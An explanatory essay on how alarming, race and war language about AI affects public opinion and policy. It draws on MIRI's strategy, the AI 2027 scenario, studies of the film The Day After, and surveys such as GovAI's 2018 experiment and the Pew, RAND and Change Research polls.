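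The talks with China may also create a need for rules at home. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Paul Triolo told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. SB 53, one of the state laws that Trump has tried to stop, already requires large developers to report serious incidents to California, so Washington could build its side of the channel on that law.

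## The case for alarming language

People who use alarming language about AI defend it with two arguments. The first is that experts who believe the danger is extreme should say so, because describing it mildly would mislead. The second is that institutions ignore slow or unfamiliar dangers until someone describes them vividly. These arguments can conflict, because an accurate statement of a frightening view usually includes qualifications that a vivid one leaves out.

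### Saying what one believes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has put the accuracy argument into practice. The goal of its 2024 communications strategy was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can support without seeming extreme, but MIRI replied that it wanted to shatter the window.

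MIRI gave three reasons for speaking bluntly. Other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, MIRI thinks lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their own children's. It accepts that it may receive fewer invitations in the short term as a result.

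One argument for alarming language is that milder words can mislead people about what an expert believes. Suppose an expert thinks AI will probably kill everyone but tells a senator that it may cause "serious disruption". The statement is true, but the senator comes away with a false belief about what the expert thinks.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares can't name the official, and this is a single anecdote, but it shows how people can soften a message for a listener who is more worried than they are.

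The accuracy argument justifies reporting a belief as a belief. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill us all can accurately say "I think AI will probably kill us all," but "AI will kill us all" is accurate only if it happens. The argument also applies equally to every sincere speaker. Aschenbrenner appears to have believed that a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive, so by this argument he was as entitled to warn of a race as Soares is to warn of extinction. A listener needs evidence about AI, beyond the speakers' sincerity, to choose between them.

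Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, bases his case on what experts as a group believe. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. People would expect a mission to deflect it. Half of AI researchers had said the same about AI, he wrote, and the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation.

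The 2022 survey he cites, by Grace's group AI Impacts, asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and people might survive the latter. The median answer was 10 percent with one wording and 5 percent with another, and most of the researchers contacted did not reply. In a larger 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. Tegmark was roughly right about how worried researchers were, but their worry was not limited to extinction. His comparison with astronomers also makes the estimates seem more reliable than they are, because they are personal judgements, like Hubinger's.

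### Getting noticed

Tegmark's title comes from a 2021 satirical film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet but can't compete with celebrity gossip. He thinks superintelligence gets little discussion for similar reasons: technology companies fear regulation, and researchers fear losing their funding. But the film is an awkward example for the argument that alarming language gets attention, because when one of its scientists vividly tells a television audience that everyone is going to die, she becomes an internet joke.

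Supporters of AI regulation disagreed about the lesson of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to demand strong, enforceable rules, but they chose a milder approach. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had not been alarming enough. He noted that Ted Cruz objected to falling behind China and J.D. Vance objected to protecting established companies, so both were treating the bill as regulation of an ordinary industry. He argues that people who really thought everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and that politicians notice the mismatch.

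Soares admits that the veto fitted both theories. A few months after he wrote his essay, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. That fits the friend's theory better. Soares could answer that requiring AI companies to publish safety plans won't prevent extinction, so SB 53 wasn't the success he wanted.

His other evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals; five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. The endorsements are good evidence that people can give blunt warnings without being dismissed. Still, praising a book is much easier than voting to shut down an industry, and Soares's friend points out that what worked in 2025 might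 not have worked in 2023.

### A forecast told as a story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues that tells the arrival of superintelligence step by step as a story. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more engaging. According to Inference Magazine's review, human researchers in the scenario stop contributing to AI progress by June 2027, and AI has automated all AI research by September. The United States and China compete to reach self-improving AI first, and each government nationalises its effort. In one of the story's two endings the Americans keep racing and the AI kills everyone, and in the other they slow down enough to keep control.

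Lifland explained the choice to write a detailed forecast in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. He said a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The claim "AI will transform security" is almost certain to be true, but it gives an official nothing to prepare for. If she reads instead about a government that learns too late what its own laboratories have built, she can ask whether anyone would tell her about such work.

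The drawback is that added details make a story less probable but often make it seem more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second event can't be more probable, because it includes the first, but the second group gave the higher estimate. Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. Kokotajlo did warn against it, telling Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the scenario was one of many possible futures and would be wrong in a number of ways.

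The story got attention. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website within a few weeks, and that Vance, by then vice president, read the scenario.

### *The Day After*

The effects of vivid warnings are better documented for nuclear war. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million of the roughly 234 million Americans watched it, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023).

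*'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) recounts that Nicholas Meyer, the director of the nuclear-war film *The Day After*, said he wanted to "clobber" his audience. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and expected the film to bring in new recruits. Supporters of the government's policy feared it would cause mass panic. Neither the recruitment nor the panic reached the scale people expected, and the hotlines that volunteers had set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

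For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random nationwide telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The film did not transform views on nuclear war or defence. The researchers also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Support for President Reagan rose, which was the one surprise. Overpeck notes that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported the nuclear freeze in 1982, so the film had few people left to convert to it.

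*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found larger effects because it asked different questions. It surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war on their minds more, thought they were less likely to survive one, were less keen to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

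Many of these changes appeared among people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. The publicity may also explain why the telephone surveys found so little, because the people who answered just before the broadcast had already heard weeks of argument about the film. But over a gap of several weeks, other news could also have affected people's answers. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva, which could have frightened people who had never heard of the film.

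Together, the surveys support a modest version of the attention argument. The film and the controversy made people think about nuclear war and some of them want to act, but did little to change which policy people favoured. The fear also predated the film. In a master's thesis, Powell shows that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, a year before the broadcast.

The film also left its political meaning open. ABC presented it as apolitical, and its makers removed a reference to new American missiles in Europe. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. Two days earlier, Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, had called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by presenting it as a reason to continue his policy.

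### What the film did to Reagan

In a more flattering account, the film changed Reagan's mind and so helped end the cold war. Lowry writes in the CNN article *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that the film "almost surely" helped to hasten the end. The account starts from Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, the day he watched a tape of the film at Camp David. He called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

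People less often quote Reagan's next thought, that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. This was already his policy. Overpeck, who also draws on Reagan's memoirs, finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Reagan kept deploying missiles in Europe and ordered faster work on a missile defence system.

Reagan did become more conciliatory towards Moscow from about that autumn, but he had other reasons. On 18 November his military chiefs briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". That day he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them America had no intention of attacking. Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted arms agreements, came to power in 1985. In *'Can anybody hear us?'* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), the historian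 Luc-André Brunet calls the film one factor among many and thinks it an exaggeration to credit it with changing the cold war's course. For years a story circulated that Reagan had sent Meyer a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 missile treaty, until Meyer himself called it a myth.

The diary shows that a vivid film could upset the most powerful person in the country, but we can't tell from it what he would have done if he had never watched the film.

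### Objections to alarm

A warning with a date in its title can be publicly discredited. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, opponents will quote *AI 2027* against everyone who warns about AI, including people who never gave a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, reply that they were never confident AGI would arrive that year. That is a fair defence, but far more people will remember the title than read the clarification. Kokotajlo's record helps a little. The scenario's website says that in 2021 he correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but got many other things wrong. Speakers can protect their credibility by stating a probability and saying in advance what would change their minds, though this makes the warning less vivid.

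Alarm might also make people give up. Steyaert (1985) predicted that *The Day After* would reduce viewers' intention to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without giving them a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents did feel less capable, yet more of them intended to act, so hopelessness and activism can rise together. The usual advice is to pair the fear with something people can do, which experiments on fear appeals have tested. MIRI, for instance, asks governments to build an "off-switch", the agreements and controls needed to halt dangerous AI development if they later chose to. An ordinary voter can do less than a government to meet that request.

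The third objection is that a vivid warning can become identified with one political side. An American news programme followed two families, one of which had demonstrated for disarmament and the other against it before *The Day After* was shown. Overpeck reports that both families agreed the film opposed deterrence, but one called it propaganda and the other called it a slap in the face to the complacent. Freeze campaigners had anticipated this problem, and one organiser proposed using the American flag to make the cause look patriotic. People who warn about AI have also tried to reach both sides. After *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo appeared on a New York Times podcast and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. So far, politicians in both American parties, such as Blumenthal and Hawley, have worried about AI risk, but that could change if one party made regulation its cause.

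Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley, who write about technology policy and oppose heavy regulation, object more broadly that the reaction to AI is a "technopanic", meaning public fear of a new technology that runs far ahead of the evidence. They argue that campaigners and journalists gain attention by exaggerating, politicians respond to the fear, and the resulting rules deprive people of the technology's benefits. The comic-book scare of the 1950s followed this pattern. A psychiatrist blamed comics for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict censorship code. Decades later, a researcher who went through the psychiatrist's papers found that he had altered his evidence.

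Such cases are a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting an alarm, but they can't refute a particular warning. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the warning, but the chemists were right, and governments agreed to phase out the gases. The technopanic argument would be stronger with a count of how often alarms of each kind proved justified. Even that count would be hard to interpret, because a warning heeded in time can look like a false alarm afterwards.

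### When a warning makes things worse

A small calculation shows how much depends on what listeners do with a warning. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 50. A public warning does 3 units of harm, through effects like needless anxiety and neglect of other problems, and cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Cost of warning | Total |
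|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Warning | 4.5% | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Warning that also speeds up a race | 5.4% | 54 | 3 | 57 |

In the last row, the warning makes rivals hurry, which raises the initial chance from 5 to 6 percent. It still persuades people to take precautions that cut the danger by a tenth, but that leaves 5.4 percent, so everyone is worse off than if the speaker had said nothing.

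A smaller side effect would also be enough, since the warning does more harm than good once it raises the initial chance above about 5.2 percent. If the speaker isn't sure whether the warning will speed up the race, but knows that speeding it up would raise the initial chance to 6 percent, the warning is worth giving only if the probability that it speeds up the race is below about 22 percent.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors would reject the 5 percent figure. If the danger is below 3 percent, reducing it by a tenth does less good than the warning does harm, and the speaker should stay quiet even if the warning has no effect on the race. But many critics of alarming language agree with MIRI that the danger is serious. They disagree with MIRI about the side effect, and the accuracy argument doesn't settle that disagreement, because a speaker who says only true things still has to choose which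 ones to emphasise.

Race and war language encourages faster AI development more plainly than a warning about loss of control does. "Whoever wins AI wins" makes the prize sound larger, and a call to win the AI war is a direct call for speed. A speaker who uses such phrases to draw attention to safety is asking listeners to hurry and be careful at once. A warning that nobody may be able to control the winner's AI gives a reason to slow down, if the audience hears all of it. Tegmark's description of the contest as a "suicide race whose only winner is 'it'" combines the image of a race with the warning about control.

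Audiences don't always take in the whole warning. Shortly after Vance read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Soares took the answer as a good sign, since Vance was treating AI as more than another industry, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance sounded intent on a suicide race. Vance may have thought this way before he read the scenario, and the interviewer had asked him to set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Still, he described a danger from AI under the Chinese government's control, whereas the worst ending in *AI 2027* comes from an AI that nobody controls.

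Kokotajlo and his colleagues had expected some misunderstanding. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events they depict do not happen. Their next essay, published in July 2026, was harder to misread. According to Axios, it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

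## How race and war messages affect opinion

A survey experiment can test whether a message about AI makes people want to hurry or slow down. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, and GovAI, the research centre Dafoe then directed, published the results in 2019. It still seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing race and war messages about AI. But the public barely recognised the technology at the time, and most respondents did not think that Google Search or Google Translate used AI.

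### Three messages about an arms race

The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population by gender, age, race and education, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

All 2,000 people read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. The control group, about a quarter of the sample, read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three further messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

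- **Stay ahead.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to spend much more on AI and work with American companies to keep ahead of China. A leaked memo from a senior security official warns of China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- **War risk.** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't understand or control, and an accident could escalate to cyber and nuclear weapons. The message ends with Musk's 2017 remark about a third world war.
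- **Common humanity.** The same paragraph about accidents leads into a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization". Hawking adds that researchers can create AI for the good of the world if they manage it properly.

Respondents then rated two policies on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was to invest more in military AI so that America doesn't fall behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if America has to give up some of its advantages.

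| Message | Agree with more military AI | Disagree | Average score, military AI | Average score, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The averages follow from GovAI's published percentages if "don't know" answers count as the overall average, which is how Zhang and Dafoe treated them.

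In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe conclude that the messages did little to change people's preferences, except that the war-risk message lowered support for military AI by a statistically significant amount. That message didn't significantly raise support for cooperation. The stay-ahead message had no significant effect on support for either, and support for military AI was slightly lower among people who read it than in the control group.

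Many respondents wanted both policies. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other to the same degree. Zhang and Dafoe report that people who read the war-risk message were more likely to see the policies as incompatible. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 for that group and −0.06 for the control group, but with about 500 people in each, a difference that small could easily be chance.

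### What "27 percent" means

With the war-risk message, agreement with military investment fell from 49 percent to 46 percent, and disagreement rose from 14 percent to 20. Zhang and Dafoe write that the message decreased agreement "by 27%", but a drop of 27 percentage points would have left agreement at 22 percent, and a drop of 27 percent from its original level would have left it at about 36.

The 27 percent seems to be the fall in the average score as a share of the control group's average. The paper doesn't explain the figure, but in its published tables the average fell from 0.61 to 0.45, or by about 0.17 before rounding, and that drop is 27 percent of the control group's 0.61.

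The 27 percent figure depends on where the scale puts zero. If GovAI had numbered the five answers from 1 to 5, the average for the same responses would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5 percent. The effect is as large as if one person in six had moved down a single step, for example from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree". That is a respectable effect for one paragraph and a quotation, but far smaller than "27 percent" suggests.

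The result is also less certain than the headline figure implies. A rough calculation that ignores the survey's weighting puts the true fall between 0.03 and 0.30 points. The experiment also tested three messages on two questions, making six comparisons. If no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. The usual correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.8 percent, and the same rough calculation gives the war-risk result a p-value of 1.5 percent. Zhang and Dafoe applied that correction to other questions in the survey but don't mention applying it here. The war-risk effect is probably real, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

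The contrast with the Hawking message is harder to explain. Both messages described the same catastrophic accidents in the same words, so that description alone was evidently not enough to lower support for military AI. If the difference isn't chance, it must come from the quotations. Perhaps the words "World War Three" made the danger easier to picture, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out his warning. People may also have trusted one man more than the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it never paired Musk's words with Hawking's name.

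Musk's name would probably affect opinion differently now. He has since founded an AI company and worked for the Trump administration, and Democrats and Republicans may react to him in opposite ways. Using the 2018 result as a guide to today's public would mean assuming that neither his reputation nor eight years of news about AI matters.

### What the control group had already read

The control group also read race rhetoric, which is a larger problem for anyone studying its effects. All participants first read that an AI arms race was beginning, and both policy questions mentioned the arms race again. The question about military AI also repeated the main argument of the stay-ahead message, that America must not fall behind China.

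The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a message to the race frame, but it can't measure the effect of the frame itself. Suppose only 35 percent of people would have wanted more military AI if nobody had mentioned a race, and the opening sentence raised this to 49 percent. The control group would still have shown 49 percent, and the results would not show the 14-point rise.

This may also be why the stay-ahead message had so little effect, since its readers had just encountered the same idea and were about to encounter it again. The same rough calculation puts the message's true effect between a fall of 0.21 points and a rise of 0.06, which is fairly good evidence that one more paragraph of this kind doesn't add much support for military AI. But the comparison doesn't measure the effect of years of speeches about a race, because those speeches reached the control group too.

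### Who Americans think is ahead

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). When asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent chose China and 12 percent the United States. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

Most measures published in 2026 put Chinese models several months behind American ones. By those measures, the most common definite answer was wrong, and only about 18 percent of those who gave a definite answer were right. But some respondents may have taken "more advanced in developing AI" to refer to robots or factories, where a reasonable person might rank China first. Pew didn't ask what people meant.

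The poll can't show whether race rhetoric caused the belief that China is ahead, which could also have come from headlines about DeepSeek or from years of using well-made Chinese products. Politicians who talk of a race usually claim instead that America leads and could lose its lead. Some listeners may have distorted "China is catching up" into "China is ahead". To find out, researchers would have to show people the message and test what they took from it.

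Americans leaned the same way before most of the current rhetoric. In 2018 GovAI asked half its respondents to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and asked the other half to rate China's. About 46 percent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 53 percent rated Chinese research that highly. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that media stories about China catching up could explain this, but they didn't test it. They never asked anyone to compare the two countries directly, so comparing their figures with Pew's doesn't show how much opinion has changed.

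Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 43 percent said extremely or very important. The groups most likely to think China is ahead cared less about American leadership, which suggests that fear of being behind is not what makes people want to lead.

| Group | US more advanced | China more advanced | US leadership extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
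| All adults | 12% | 36% | 43% |
| Men | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 7% | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 43% | 34% |

The table does not fit well with the simple explanation that alarm about China produces support for racing. Republicans may be hearing from Trump both that America is winning and that it has to win, and someone can accept both claims. Group averages can also hide a different pattern among individuals, and Republicans who think China is ahead might still care most about American leadership. Age makes a larger difference than party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

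### Leadership and safety in the polls

An earlier survey seems to show much stronger support for winning. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, gave "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a must-win competition.

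Most of the difference between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent disappears when similar cut-off points are used. In RAND's detailed figures, 37 percent chose 10 and 7 percent chose 9, so about 44 percent gave one of the top two scores, close to Pew's share for "extremely" or "very" important. If Pew had also counted the 34 percent who said "somewhat important", it could have reported 77 percent. Public opinion may have changed little between the surveys, which were more than a year apart.

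RAND's "resounding yes" is also a stronger conclusion than its survey question supports. Respondents rated how important American leadership was, and they could give a 10 to any number of other goals. They could therefore rate leadership as critical without thinking it was worth abandoning safety rules.

The same survey, conducted in March and April 2025, also asked about safety. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that 78 percent of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 percent rated it 10. Both figures are higher than those for leadership. The same three researchers had also written RAND's report on leadership, which left these answers out. Politicians could accurately quote this survey to support either racing or regulation.

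If 72 percent rate leadership at 6 or more and 78 percent rate oversight at 6 or more, at least 50 percent must rate both that highly. So at least half the public wants America to lead and also wants someone to supervise the most powerful systems. Race talk in Congress often presents these goals as alternatives, but most people don't start from that assumption.

The survey also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, but among people who chose some form of management, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, as Sargent and colleagues found. This would be consistent with fear of China making people less willing to share control, but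 both attitudes could also come from a general distrust of foreigners.

RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that this worry reflects views of China in general more than views of AI. If so, AI race rhetoric may often appeal to a fear its audience already has.

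### When voters have to choose

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. The survey, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, asked directly about the trade-off between stricter AI rules and the lead over China. Separate questions about each goal can't show which one people would give up. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might mean losing the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

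The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so voters could prefer stricter rules and still care about competition.

The Change Research survey is a useful test of the race argument because respondents heard the argument and most still chose regulation. But Swartz gives no percentages, and a 51 percent majority would mean something very different from a 75 percent one. The survey also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the argument changed people's answers. If 80 percent of voters wanted stricter rules when China wasn't mentioned and 55 percent wanted them when it was, the argument would have reduced support by 25 percentage points, even though a majority still favored the rules.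 Change Research could have measured this effect by leaving China out of the question for a random half of its sample.

The wording also matters. The question presented stricter rules as a certain benefit and losing the lead as a possible drawback, but specified neither. One voter may have pictured protections for children, and another a year-long ban on new models. A pollster who asked whether America should accept Chinese control of the most powerful military technology in return for more paperwork would get a different majority, but would learn just as little about support for any particular law.

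A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign had a similar result to Change Research's. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright was more widespread than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations whose members include actors, musicians and writers, and AI threatens many of their jobs. Jones gives no sample size or percentages in the article's text. Comparing support for separate statements is also weaker evidence than asking people to choose between them, because hardly anyone opposes "guardrails", while "leading China" sounds like a contest that some people would rather avoid.

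A sponsor mostly influences which questions a pollster asks and which answers make the headline. An artists' coalition has reason to ask about copyright, and to publish the poll only if the answers help its case. Sponsors on other sides of the AI debate have their own interests. RAND paid for its survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts. GovAI's funders included Good Ventures, a foundation that also supports work on AI safety. When two polls seem to conflict, differences in their questions and cut-off points are usually a better explanation than a sudden change in public opinion.

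The polls suggest that many Americans want their country to lead in AI and that most want the technology supervised. When a pollster makes voters choose between the two, more of them seem to choose supervision. These figures give little support to officials who cite public opinion as a reason to drop safety rules for the sake of the race.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

The war-risk message in the GovAI experiment made people slightly less willing to invest in military AI. However, a much larger recent study found that the more people feared AI, the more they wanted armies to use it.

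*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents were asked about six military uses of AI that differed in whether the system was involved in killing and how much it decided without a person. Support was lower for lethal uses and for systems that decided more on their own. In every country, people were least willing to accept a system that kills with no human control.

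The strongest predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected them to be less so. The researchers suggest that some people may see AI as a strategic necessity for their own side because it is dangerous.

Critics of race and war rhetoric worry about this inference. But the study did not show people any messages, so it can't establish that making people more afraid of AI would increase their support for its military use. People who expect AI to be very powerful may see large risks and also want their army to have it, without the first belief causing the second. "Risk" can also mean many things, from lost jobs to accidental war, and the GovAI message was about war specifically. Even fears about war can lead to different views, since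 someone who worries that other countries will misuse AI has a reason to arm, while someone who worries that their own country's AI will start a war by mistake has a reason not to.

Principled objections to machines making life-and-death decisions were linked mainly to attitudes toward fully autonomous killing, and only weakly to attitudes toward the wider set of uses. A campaign against "killer robots" might therefore strengthen opposition to those weapons without making people less willing to let AI choose targets for a human to approve.

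### "War" and "race" as metaphors

The best comparison of the words "war" and "race" comes from research on climate change. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017), people read a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The versions differed only in whether they called these efforts a war against climate change, called them a race against it, or simply called climate change an issue. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*.

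Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to save energy and resources. It made no difference whether the article stressed near or distant goals. Readers of the version with no metaphor tended to fall in between, so calling the problem a race seems to have made it feel slightly less urgent.

Calling AI a race may not calm people down, because the opponent in the AI race is another country. In the climate article, everyone was on the same side against a problem. The closest equivalent in AI would be a "race to make AI safe" or a "war against AI accidents", and few politicians talk that way.

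A person who feels more urgency about climate change can help by using less energy, but urgency about AI could lead people to support either building it faster to beat China or building it more carefully to avoid accidents. The climate experiment suggests that war language can raise alarm, but it doesn't show which of these two AI policies alarmed people would choose.

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau later concluded in *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018) that the effects of war metaphors depend so heavily on context that blanket claims for or against them are misguided.

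A later experiment also found that alarming people more doesn't always persuade them more. According to Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America*, war metaphors about climate change raised anxiety among both Democrats and Republicans, especially Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become more willing to act. If messages about AI work similarly, a speaker who frightens an audience with talk of "World War III" can't assume that the audience has moved towards the speaker's policy.

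### The missing experiment

Unlike the GovAI study, the climate study included a version with no metaphor. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied whether people hear about an AI race at all.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest among recent work to testing these effects. It describes a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical policies with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but that result was not statistically significant. These results make it hard to argue that race talk has turned the public against safety or cooperation. But everyone answered without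 a race message, so the experiment did not test whether such a message would weaken those preferences.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Participants would all read the same facts about American and Chinese AI, but one group's text would call the situation a race, another's would call it an arms race, and a third's would use neither term. Researchers would then need to ask about safety rules and military spending without using either term or mentioning China. They should also ask which country is ahead and whether second place would be a disaster, because critics claim that the race frame creates false beliefs as well as bad policy preferences.

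To reliably detect a five-point change in support from a starting point of about 50 percent, such a study would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, three times as many as GovAI had in 2018. It would also help to question the same people again a few weeks later. Most Americans have already heard that AI is a race, so one more article might have no effect on them, or an effect that fades within days. A small result would then mean that the phrase adds little now, though it could still have influenced opinion earlier.

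## How warnings of extinction affect concern and action

Critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, as the editors of Nature argued in 2023. Some campaigners who take the danger of extinction seriously complain instead that people notice the warnings and then do nothing. Researchers have tested the first complaint fairly directly. The evidence on the second is thinner, and some of the best comes from other subjects, such as health and climate change.

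### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, which tested whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

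Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided each sample into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group's headlines presented AI as an existential threat, another's covered immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

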